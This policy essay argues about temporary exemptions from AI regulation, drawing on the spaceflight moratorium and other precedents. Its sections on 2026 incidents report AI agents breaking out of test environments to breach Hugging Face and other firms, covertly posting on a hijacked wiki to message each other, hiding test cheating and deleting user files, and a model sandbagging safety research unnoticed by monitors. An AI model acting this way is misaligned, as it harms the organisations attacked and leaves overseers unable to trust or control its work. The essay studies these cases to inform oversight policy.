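A learning period differs from a permanent exemption only in having an end date. The US ban on safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft is still in force nearly 14 years after its original end date, and the US ban on taxing internet access has become permanent. Time limits have held better for individual tests in regulatory sandboxes, because a firm needs new permission to continue when its test ends.

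### Eight extensions for spaceflight

Congress has extended the original eight-year bar eight times, so the wait will have lasted 23 years if it ends on the current date.

The dates in the table come from the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Each is the first day the FAA could propose general safety rules for crew and passengers, so accounts that use the last day of the ban give dates one day earlier. The Congressional Research Service puts the original end date at October 1, 2012, but the 2004 act set it at eight years after enactment, which was on December 23, 2004.

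The reasons given here for the extensions are those of their supporters. SpaceNews (2023), a trade publication, attributed the early extensions to a shortage of flights on which to base rules. When Congress was negotiating a longer extension, Representative Brian Babin, who chaired the House space subcommittee, also argued that more data was needed, according to SpaceNews (2024).

| End date | Law that set it | Reason given | New reporting duties |
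|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, December 2004 | Room for a new industry to develop | Original period |
| October 1, 2015 | FAA Modernization and Reform Act, February 2012 | Too few flights | None |
| April 1, 2016 | Short FAA extension, September 2015 | Stopgap | None |
| October 1, 2023 | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, November 2015 | Too few flights | Reports on standards, readiness and possible rules; an independent review |
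| January 1, 2024 | Temporary government funding act, September 2023 | Stopgap | None |
| March 9, 2024 | Short FAA extension, December 2023 | Stopgap | None |
| May 11, 2024 | Short FAA extension, March 2024 | Stopgap | None |
| January 1, 2025 | FAA Reauthorization Act, May 2024 | More flight data needed | None |
| January 1, 2028 | Defense authorization act, December 2024 | Too little experience to guide rules | None |

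Of the eight extensions, only the one in the November 2015 law required anyone to produce evidence in return for more time. It was also the only one in a law mainly about commercial space. The other seven were in aviation bills, a funding bill and a 1,813-page defense bill, and each just replaced one date with another.

Congress was late with a long-term FAA bill in 2023 and 2024, so it passed stopgaps that extended the agency's existing arrangements, including the bar on passenger rules for spaceflight. Three of the eight extensions became law the day before the bar would have ended. In May 2024 Congress missed the deadline. The bar lapsed on May 11, which left the FAA formally free to propose passenger rules until a new extension became law on May 16.

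The agency had no rules to propose. Kelvin Coleman, who ran its space office, had said the year before that it had no recommendations waiting "in a file cabinet somewhere".

The evidence that Congress ordered in 2015 came too late to be much use. The FAA's first report on which activities might need rules was due in March 2018 and arrived 11 months late. The second was due by March 31, 2022, but the agency delivered it on September 29, 2023, two days before the bar was due to end and one day before the next stopgap became law. RAND's independent review, published in April 2023, advised Congress to let the bar lapse, but Congress extended it five times in the next 21 months.

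The FAA wanted the bar to end too. It told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready, and in February 2024 Minh Nguyen, an official in its space office, said "we should be ready to regulate when the moratorium sunsets". But the agency was still waiting for advice from its rulemaking committee. Mary Lynne Dittmar, the committee's co-chair and an executive at the space station company Axiom Space, thought its members "should not be watching the clock". The committee reported in April 2025, so if the bar had ended that January, the FAA could have proposed rules before receiving its advice.

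The FAA's preparation has since weakened. The agency closed COMSTAC in 2025, although the law still requires the FAA to work on standards with that panel "or its successor organization". When the bar ends, the FAA must consider industry standards as described in the reports under the 2015 law, and the newest of those reports will be more than four years old by then.

Congress has a little over a year to decide what to do. The Congressional Research Service briefing of November 2026 sets out the options and mentions no pending bill to extend the bar past 2028, but that means little this far ahead of the deadline. The last extension was in the Senate's version of the defense bill by September 2024, less than four months before the bar was due to end (SpaceNews, 2024). If Congress follows the same pattern, a new extension would probably appear in a defense or aviation bill in the second half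 of 2027.

### Why renewal is the easy outcome

If Congress does nothing, the spaceflight bar ends and the FAA regains its authority on January 1, 2028. Extending the bar requires a new law, but the companies that wanted an extension had much to gain, and almost nobody else was paying attention.

At a Senate hearing in October 2023, SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all asked for more time before binding rules, according to Payload, a space news outlet. Rules would cost each of them money, and some companies feared having to disclose trade secrets. William Gerstenmaier of SpaceX told the senators that premature rules risked "freezing the industry at an early stage".

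Rules would protect a few hundred crew members and passengers, most of whom had wanted to fly under the existing arrangements. No passenger had died, so there were no bereaved families to testify. The FAA could give its view in reports and speeches, but it had no voters supporting it.

The choice of bill also mattered, because a senator who thought the bar should end in January 2025 would have had to vote against the whole defense bill to register the objection.

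Letting the bar lapse also gives politicians very little to point to. Under the law, the FAA only "may propose" rules, so it could choose not to. If it did start work on them, companies would face the prospect of regulation at once, but passengers would see no difference for several years.

RAND argued that the companies had their own reason to accept an end date, because Congress would be less likely to force through bad rules after a fatal crash if the FAA had started work on rules gradually. This is good advice for the industry as a whole, but each company can reasonably hope that any fatal crash will involve another company, or that none will happen.

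Opponents of a regulatory learning period for AI predict that companies would lobby to extend it. The spaceflight record supports that prediction, but spaceflight passengers never had allies like the broad coalition that fought a ban on state AI laws. In 2025 Congress kept that ban out of the annual defense bill, which had carried the spaceflight extension a year earlier. The same coalition would presumably fight an extension of the AI learning period.

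When the spaceflight bar ends, there are no passenger rules waiting to take effect. A temporary ban on enforcing state AI laws would leave those laws in place, so California could enforce SB 53 again the day the ban ended. That end date would matter more than the spaceflight one, and AI developers would have a stronger reason to get it postponed.

### Was the industry just slow to grow?

Supporters of the spaceflight bar can reasonably defend the early extensions. No new flights had taken place by the first deadline in 2012, and by 2015 no US company had carried a paying passenger to space. Babin told a conference in 2024 that Congress had kept extending the period so that companies and the FAA could collect data on many vehicles "over a large number of launches". On this view, Congress extended the period because the industry had grown more slowly than forecast.

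That defense had weakened by 2023, after three years of regular flights with people on board. Companies could still answer that most of the growth was in operations without people, which rose from 32 in 2018 to 112 in 2023 by GAO's count, and that three very different vehicles accounted for the rest. But they did not say how many flights would be enough. Two of the three companies have since paused passenger flights, so companies will be able to argue again in 2027 that there have been too few.

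Some supporters gave reasons that had nothing to do with learning. Duncan Rankin, an adviser to Senator Ted Cruz, said in 2024 that companies had every incentive to bring people home safely and doubted that "bureaucrats in a cubicle" had a greater one. If this argument is right, it will still apply in 2040, whatever has been learned by then. Adam Weiss, a lawyer for the House Transportation Committee's aviation subcommittee, pointed out that companies in other forms of transport have the same incentive, and "we still have accidents".

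The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, asks in its briefing *ASD Primary Objectives* for the temporary bar on safety rules to last at least eight more years and for passengers to keep relying on informed consent indefinitely.

The industry has not always got the extension it wanted. A House committee approved a bill to keep the bar until October 2031, and a Senate bill would have added five years, but neither advanced. Companies got a three-year extension, which SpaceNews called a "consolation prize". The repeated end dates have at least forced companies to keep asking for extensions.

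Slow growth could not justify extending an AI learning period, because developers release new models every few months. Supporters of an extension would be more likely to argue that the technology was changing too quickly to write good rules. They could also repeat that argument at every deadline, since nobody has said how much the technology would have to slow down before binding rules could begin.

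### Internet taxes and financial pilots

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, one of Thierer's two precedents for an AI learning period, began as a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access. Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and then several times for short periods in 2014 and 2015. The ban lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, though Congress backdated the 2004 renewal to cover the second gap. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent in a bill about customs and trade. A few states that had taxed internet access before the ban could continue until June 2020.

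The 1998 act also created a commission of federal, state and local officials and business representatives to study the question. It reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority the act required for formal recommendations, so Congress had to decide without them.

The ban probably became permanent because it worked and voters liked it. Lawmakers are entitled to make an experiment permanent, but a permanent ban on safety rules would need much better evidence that nothing serious had gone wrong.

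Sandboxes combine short tests with schemes that last for years. The UK scheme has no end date, but each firm's test does. When a test ends, the ordinary rules apply again and the firm has to get full permission or stop, so delay harms the firm and not its customers.

Utah's AI law shows the same contrast. The 2024 act created a "learning laboratory" in which companies can run tests under relaxed rules agreed with the state. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the company can extend it once. Legislators wrote the act to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect, and then moved that date to July 2027. They had little experience to judge it by at that point, which supports the extension but also shows that one year was too short to evaluate the act.

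The European Union has tried to build the decision about what happens next into the law. Since March 2023, its pilot regime has let firms trade and settle securities recorded on distributed ledgers, such as blockchains, with exemptions from some financial rules. Each permission lasts up to six years. The law required the European Securities and Markets Authority to review the regime by March 2026, after which the European Commission had to report on whether to extend it, change it, end it or make it permanent.

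In June 2025, the authority recommended making the regime permanent. Regulators had approved only three operators by then. Few firms want to build a trading platform on a permission that might lapse, so the temporary design was probably one reason for the low take-up. An end date can therefore reduce how much experience a pilot produces.

### The EU's deferral after the rules had passed

The EU took the reverse approach to a learning period. Its AI Act set the rules first and gave companies time to prepare. Unless lawmakers intervened, duties for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that help decide whom to hire, would begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into products like medical devices would follow a year later.

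According to the National Law Review, an amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the rules for hiring programs by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

The official reason for the delay was that companies could not yet see how to comply. Europe's standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would have turned the Act's general requirements into tests and procedures, and some countries had not named the authorities that would enforce it. These were real problems, but the delay also rewarded firms that had done nothing and left those that had prepared early with costs their competitors had put off. People whose job applications are screened by AI will wait longer for the Act's protections.

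In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates above. Parliament and the member states dropped this trigger and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they prevent late standards from delaying the duties. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty.

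The duties for general-purpose models began on time, about three weeks after the publication of a code of practice that showed developers how to comply. Far fewer companies had to comply, which also helped. A legal deadline seems more likely to hold when guidance on how to comply is ready.

### Designs that make an end date harder to move

No Congress can stop a later one from changing a law, so no end date is completely binding. But lawmakers can decide what happens if nobody acts, and make an extension harder to hide in a larger bill.

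#### Automatic rules

Congress could write a fallback rule that takes effect at the end date unless the responsible agency has issued a better one, as it did in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. If the Environmental Protection Agency had not set treatment standards by May 1990, companies would have lost the right to put the remaining untreated waste in landfills. The agency issued the last standards that month. The fallback was so strict that the companies needed the agency to finish on time, whereas spaceflight companies have had no reason to want the FAA to hurry.

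A strict fallback for frontier AI would have to be written before the learning happened, which is the mistake a learning period is supposed to prevent. Congress could avoid most of this problem by choosing a fallback that doesn't prescribe a design, such as yearly outside audits for the largest developers. It would also have to ensure there were enough qualified auditors when the fallback took effect, or it would face the choice the EU faced in 2026, between unworkable duties and another delay.

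#### Triggers tied to activity

A law can end a deferral when an industry reaches a certain size, regardless of the date. The EU's blockchain pilot works partly this way. If the securities on one operator's system reach a total value of €9 billion, the operator must start its plan for leaving the pilot.

Ending the bar after a set number of flights with people on board would have answered the argument about slow growth in spaceflight. With a limit of 30 flights, the bar would have ended in about October 2022, without any extensions. With a limit of 100, it would still have been in force in December 2025, when the total was 60. Any number would be partly arbitrary, but Congress would have had to choose it before knowing which companies would benefit.

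Commercial activity is a poorer guide for frontier models, because the worst harms don't depend on how many customers a developer has. Congress could use a commercial trigger for rules that protect ordinary users and independent tests of dangerous abilities for other rules.

#### Independent review with consequences

Congress paid for an independent review of the spaceflight bar and was free to ignore it. It gave much more weight to a commission's advice on closing military bases. Once the president approved the commission's list of bases, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Congress rejected none of the five lists between 1988 and 2005.

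An AI pause could use a similar procedure. The pause would end on its date unless an independent body recommended more time and named the evidence the extra time would produce. Congress would then hold a separate vote on the extension. The reviewers would need to be independent of the agency as well as the industry, since a regulator has an interest in getting its powers back.

The review should also come early. For a three-year pause starting in January 2027, a report in January 2029 would give Congress a year to debate it and the agency a year to prepare. The pause should end on time even if the report is late, or anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could do so by delaying the report. A future Congress could still repeal all of this with a clause in a defense bill, but it would have to override a procedure created to prevent that, and opponents could more easily explain what was happening.

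## What AI incidents and disclosures already show

Thierer's argument that lawmakers know too little about AI to write good rules dates from 2024, when most of the dangers were still predictions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, says that risks once thought hypothetical have become "serious, documented concerns".

Lack of evidence is now a weaker reason to delay binding rules, though how much weaker depends on the rule. Officials have enough evidence to require developers to report when a model escapes a test environment, but not enough to tell them how to train a model that won't try to escape.

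### What each channel has produced

Governments and the public learn about AI failures through five main channels. Two of these are reporting duties, which have so far produced the least public information.

| Channel | Compulsory? | Known yield by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to California under SB 53 | Yes, for a narrow set of incidents | No public total yet |
| Serious-incident reports to the European Commission | Yes, for the most capable models on the market | One confirmed, from OpenAI |
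| Public incident databases | No | More than 1,300 incidents in one database |
| Developers' system cards and incident statements | Partly | Most of what is known about the escapes of 2026 |
| Tests by government institutes | No | Findings on models that developers agree to share |

In California, developers file incident reports through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must start producing yearly anonymized reports on incidents in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports developers have filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to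 date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Officials might not learn much even from a full set of these reports. A developer could fit an incident report into one paragraph, since the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

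In November 2025, the European Commission published a more detailed form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). In September 2026, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, although the AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

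Public databases have many more entries. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,300 incidents, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from press articles, with summaries written by AI. One July entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes a model that erased users' files and business databases without their consent. These databases can show that a type of everyday failure keeps happening, but not how often, because nobody counts the times people used a model without trouble. The spaceflight record, though tiny, does include the flights that went well.

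Developers describe a new model's tests and known problems in system cards. Outsiders can use these cards, together with safety frameworks, to compare a company's promises with later events. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards its framework called for when it used a high-risk model heavily in-house.

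Government institutes can test models before public release, but the UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that its behavior might be being tested. Because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, incidents outside such tests are more valuable as evidence, and developers are the main source of information about them.

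### Agents that got out of their test environments

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had suffered a breach. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test, and it disclosed this the next day. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

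OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment.

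After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The review began on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic could have found it months sooner if it had looked.

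Outsiders discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a German wiki for two months in the spring and made roughly 18,000 posts, which they used to pass messages to each other. Gizmodo names four researchers who drew attention to the case. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, but Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

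#### Did anyone have to disclose them?

US law did not clearly require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behavior.

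The state's reading is questionable because the agents hid their activity from OpenAI during a test designed to measure hacking skill, not concealment. The law also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and California could still argue that the episode did not show one.

The EU's duty to report begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it was already in public use by July 12, when the OECD recorded the deleted files. The wiki case also fits the EU's rules badly, because the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches (five days) and serious harm (15 days), but the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage.

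#### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that supply incomplete information.

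*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this.

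When voluntary answers fell short, European officials had a specialist office that could demand better ones, while American officials have had to use general powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and got little.

#### Which rules the escapes support

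The clearest lesson is that developers should have to report any escape that reaches an outside system, even if it harms no one, happens during a test or involves an unreleased model, and promptly tell the affected organization. Requiring them to keep records of test runs would also help, since Anthropic could search for old incidents only because it had kept its records.

The evidence also supports a modest performance-based rule requiring developers to be able to detect an escape quickly and stop the test. OpenAI's staff had warnings but let the test continue, so the rule should also make someone responsible for acting on an alert.

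A detailed rule on how to build a test environment would be harder to justify. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models got out because of mistakes in setting up the tests. A rule written around either case would probably have missed the other.

California is already moving beyond reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) cites "dozens" of recent escapes. It recommends wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order emergency shutdowns. The escapes directly justify wider reporting, but they give less support to the proposed standards because the state would still have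 to work out what those should contain.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The worry that rules entrench large firms hardly applies to a duty to report break-ins, because reporting them would cost a careful small company almost nothing.

### Worse work on safety research

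On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

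OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The company probably didn't have to disclose any of this, because nobody was harmed and no outside system was affected. A lawyer could call the behavior deception, but would struggle to show that a few badly done coding tasks made a catastrophe more likely.

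The finding still matters for regulation because developers increasingly use AI for safety work. If a model does that work badly without the developer noticing, the developer could publish an honest safety report that is wrong. A transparency duty could require developers to say whether they have checked for this problem and what they found.

Nobody knows what causes the gap OpenAI found, so a legislature that now prescribed a training method to fix it would be guessing. This is the best example from 2026 for people who want to wait before writing design rules. But OpenAI found the gap only by running an experiment, and no US law requires other developers to run one.

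### No accident board for AI

The AI Incident Database has more than 20 times as many entries as there have been US commercial spaceflights with people on board. Having few events to learn from was a reasonable excuse for delaying spaceflight rules, but it doesn't justify delaying rules for AI. AI lacks an independent body to investigate its failures.

When SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation. The board can inspect wreckage and records, compel witnesses to testify, and publish what it finds. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and federal law limits the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which it criticized after the crash.

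The closest equivalent after the Hugging Face breach was a 91-page study by two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them and gave them about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their reasoning. It limited the study to June 26 through July 13, according to Mission Local, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident, so they couldn't investigate why staff had let the test continue after the June alert.

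METR and Redwood's study was still very useful. Press accounts had described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The study found that the agents could already produce answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could hide their cheating. A regulator relying on the press accounts might have told developers to protect their test answers better, which would not have addressed the main motive.

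The Commission and the state attorneys general can compel companies to answer questions, but their main job is to establish whether a company broke the law. A company facing a fine will volunteer as little as possible. An accident board has a better chance of finding out what went wrong because it can't punish anyone.

Congress could create such a board for AI as part of a learning period, without writing any design rules. The board would need developers to report near misses, preserve their records and let investigators examine unreleased models. Aircraft investigators depend on a similar rule that requires airliners to carry flight recorders. The main practical problem would be hiring people who understand frontier models, because AI companies compete for the same experts and pay them far more.

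### How much comes out without a legal duty

People who favor waiting can point out that evidence is accumulating without binding rules. No US law clearly required OpenAI's 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's search of old tests or the November report. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search two days later, and Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own. Spaceflight companies shared much less over 20 years. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring, so companies are learning from these failures as well as disclosing them.

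Critics reply that the public knows only what companies chose to reveal or could no longer hide. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about the wiki until outsiders exposed it, and its full account of the missed warnings came out on August 26, three months after the first one. According to Forlini, OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given its agents.

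OpenAI's November report included embarrassing results that outsiders could hardly have found, which shows that a company will sometimes reveal a great deal. But a learning period needs evidence from every developer, including those that would rather not look for problems. Anthropic encouraged other labs to review their past tests as it had, but a lab that declined would break no US law. If a developer reports no escapes, its models may never have escaped, or it may never have checked.

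Voluntary disclosure also makes the most open companies look the most dangerous. The Commission is considering formal proceedings against two companies that told it about their break-ins, while a lab that never searched its old tests has nothing to report. That lab's lawyers could now reasonably advise it not to search them. Requiring all large developers to search their test records and report what they find would remove the advantage of not looking.

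## When waiting is worth its cost

A legislature learns nothing from another year without rules if developers never look for problems or never report them. Economists made this point more generally in the 1970s, when they studied the value of keeping a decision open.

### The value of an open option

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why waiting can be valuable. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland now, or leave it standing and decide later. It will eventually learn how valuable the forest's species are, but it can't undo the clearing. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of farming with the average value of the forest. This undervalues the forest because it leaves out the value of being able to choose again with better information, which economists call option value.

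*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example of how much waiting can add. A government leaves a forest standing for now and later learns whether its species are valuable. If they are, and the government keeps the forest, the forest is worth 320 in total. If they are not, it is worth 60 if kept and 140 if cleared later. If the two findings are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, because the government keeps a valuable forest and clears a poor one.

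The extra 40 depends entirely on learning something by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this reasoning is formally the same as a company's when it postpones building a factory. The company's option to postpone also has value only because it learns by waiting.

Arrow and Fisher wanted to postpone the irreversible act, which in the example is clearing the forest, although people sometimes cite this theory as a reason to delay regulation. They conclude in their abstract that an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". A learning period instead postpones the rule while developers go on releasing models. Nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer publishes them, so option value favors delaying the release.

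### When the rule is also hard to undo

Supporters of a learning period can reply that rules are hard to undo too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied both kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. A clean-air rule may force a power company to buy equipment it can't resell, which is a reason to wait until the rule is clearly needed. But pollution may stay in the air for decades, which is a reason to act early. The two effects "work in opposite directions", and ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both.

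In Pindyck's simplest case, the harm from each unit of pollution varies randomly over time, and the government can pay once to end the emissions permanently. Without uncertainty, it should act when the present value of the harm equals the cost. With uncertainty, Pindyck multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future becomes harder to predict. If the harm has no trend and swings by about 20% a year, and the discount rate is 4%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the present value of the harm is twice the cost.

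This argument for delay is respectable and may apply widely. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the cost of being stuck with a policy often matters more than irreversible environmental damage. Sims counts political inflexibility as part of that cost, which fits the complaint that bad laws are hard to repeal.

Two features of Pindyck's case make it a poor guide to frontier AI. The harm changes smoothly, so the government can watch it approach the trigger, whereas an AI-assisted epidemic might come without much warning. The government also pays the whole cost of the policy on the day it acts. By contrast, if Congress required companies to report incidents and repealed the rule a year later, the companies would have lost very little, so there is not much reason to wait before imposing it. A licensing agency would be much harder to abolish, because it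 would have staff and procedures, and companies would have built their plans around it.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose a government can adopt a safety rule now or wait a year. The choice depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the technology is dangerous
- *C*, the cost of the rule if the technology is safe and the rule is therefore needless
- *D*, the harm from one more year without the rule if the technology is dangerous
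- *q*, the chance that a year of waiting reveals the truth

If the government adopts the rule now, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits, it expects to lose *pD* in harm during the year. Suppose that it then adopts the rule unless it has learned that the technology is safe. It will still pay for a needless rule if the technology is safe and nobody has found out, so it expects to lose a further (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C*. Comparing the two totals, waiting pays when

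*q*(1 − *p*)*C* > *pD*.

The left side is the saving from discovering in time that the rule is needless, and the right side is the expected harm during the wait. If *p* is 0.1, *C* is 20 and *D* is 50, the left side is 18*q* and the right side is 5, so *q* must exceed about 0.28. Waiting can therefore make sense even when a year of danger would do more harm than a needless rule, but only if the year has more than about a 28% chance of settling the question. That is a demanding requirement, given that 22 years of commercial flights have not settled how dangerous any one spacecraft is.

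#### If the default is to keep waiting

The calculation changes if the government keeps extending the wait until it learns whether the technology is dangerous, as Congress has more or less done with spaceflight. A dangerous technology then does harm each year until somebody discovers the danger, which takes 1/*q* years on average, so the expected loss is *pD*/*q*. The table compares the choices using the same numbers as before.

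| Chance that a year reveals the truth | Adopt now | Wait one year, then adopt unless proved safe | Keep waiting until the truth is known | Keep waiting, with harm doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 21.2 | 50 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 18 | 18.5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 18 | 14 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 18 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

If the harm stays the same each year, renewing the wait has the same break-even value of *q* as a single year's wait, 0.28. Above that value, renewal is the better choice because each extra year is also worthwhile. The danger is overestimating how fast people will learn. If *q* is really 0.1, then compared with adopting the rule at once, a single year's wait loses 3.2 more and endless renewal loses 32 more. A firm end date, after which a rule takes effect, limits the loss from that mistake.

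If the harm doubles every year, the default matters far more. A government that keeps renewing the learning period does better than one that adopts binding rules now only if *q* is above 0.64. If *q* is 0.5 or below, the expected loss from renewing grows without limit.

#### Rules take time to write

So far the rule has taken effect as soon as the government chose it. Suppose instead that the rule takes two years to write and the harm doubles each year, from 50 to 100 to 200. The public is unprotected for the first two years whatever the government does. If the government waits a year before starting, the public is also unprotected in the third year, when the harm is 200. The expected harm from that extra year is 20, and waiting can save at most 18, so waiting is never worthwhile, even if the year is certain to reveal the truth.

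This treats the start of drafting as a final commitment, but a government can abandon a draft if the technology proves safe, which strengthens the case for starting early. With the original numbers, no growth in harm and two years of drafting, postponing the start by a year helps only if the truth about the technology's safety emerges in the third year and not before. The chance of this is *q*(1 − *q*)², which is at most about 0.15, so the delay saves at most 2.7 and adds 5 in expected harm.

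Even a draft rule can be burdensome, because companies react to rules they expect. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Still, preparing a rule is usually much less burdensome than imposing one. The spaceflight law bars the FAA from even proposing most passenger rules, so the agency can't do most of this preparation during the wait.

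### Rule-making time and model releases

Drafting a safety rule can take years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA estimated that a final passenger rule would take five years from April 2023, when it set up its industry committee, and the rule would have taken effect some time after publication. A developer that released a model every four months would release 15 in that time.

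The next table shows how high *q* must be for a one-year wait to be worthwhile if the government can't drop the rule once it has started writing it. As before, *p* is 0.1, *C* is 20 and *D* is 50.

| Yearly growth in harm | Rule ready at once | Two years to write | Five years to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.63 | Never pays |
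| 100% | 0.28 | Never pays | Never pays |

If drafting takes five years, growth in potential harm of about 30% a year is enough to rule out waiting altogether. Nobody has measured how fast the potential harm from frontier models grows. It may grow more slowly than their abilities, because developers add safeguards and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. But those abilities are growing much faster than 30% a year. The programming tasks that agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in length in the year before the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

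Some kinds of rule also take longer to draft than others. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, because a reporting duty needs little technical detail. The EU took 29 months to go from passing the AI Act to enforcing its duties for general-purpose models. A detailed standard for testing dangerous abilities would probably take at least that long. So a late start does the most harm for the rules that would take longest to write, which are the ones supporters of a learning period most want to postpone.

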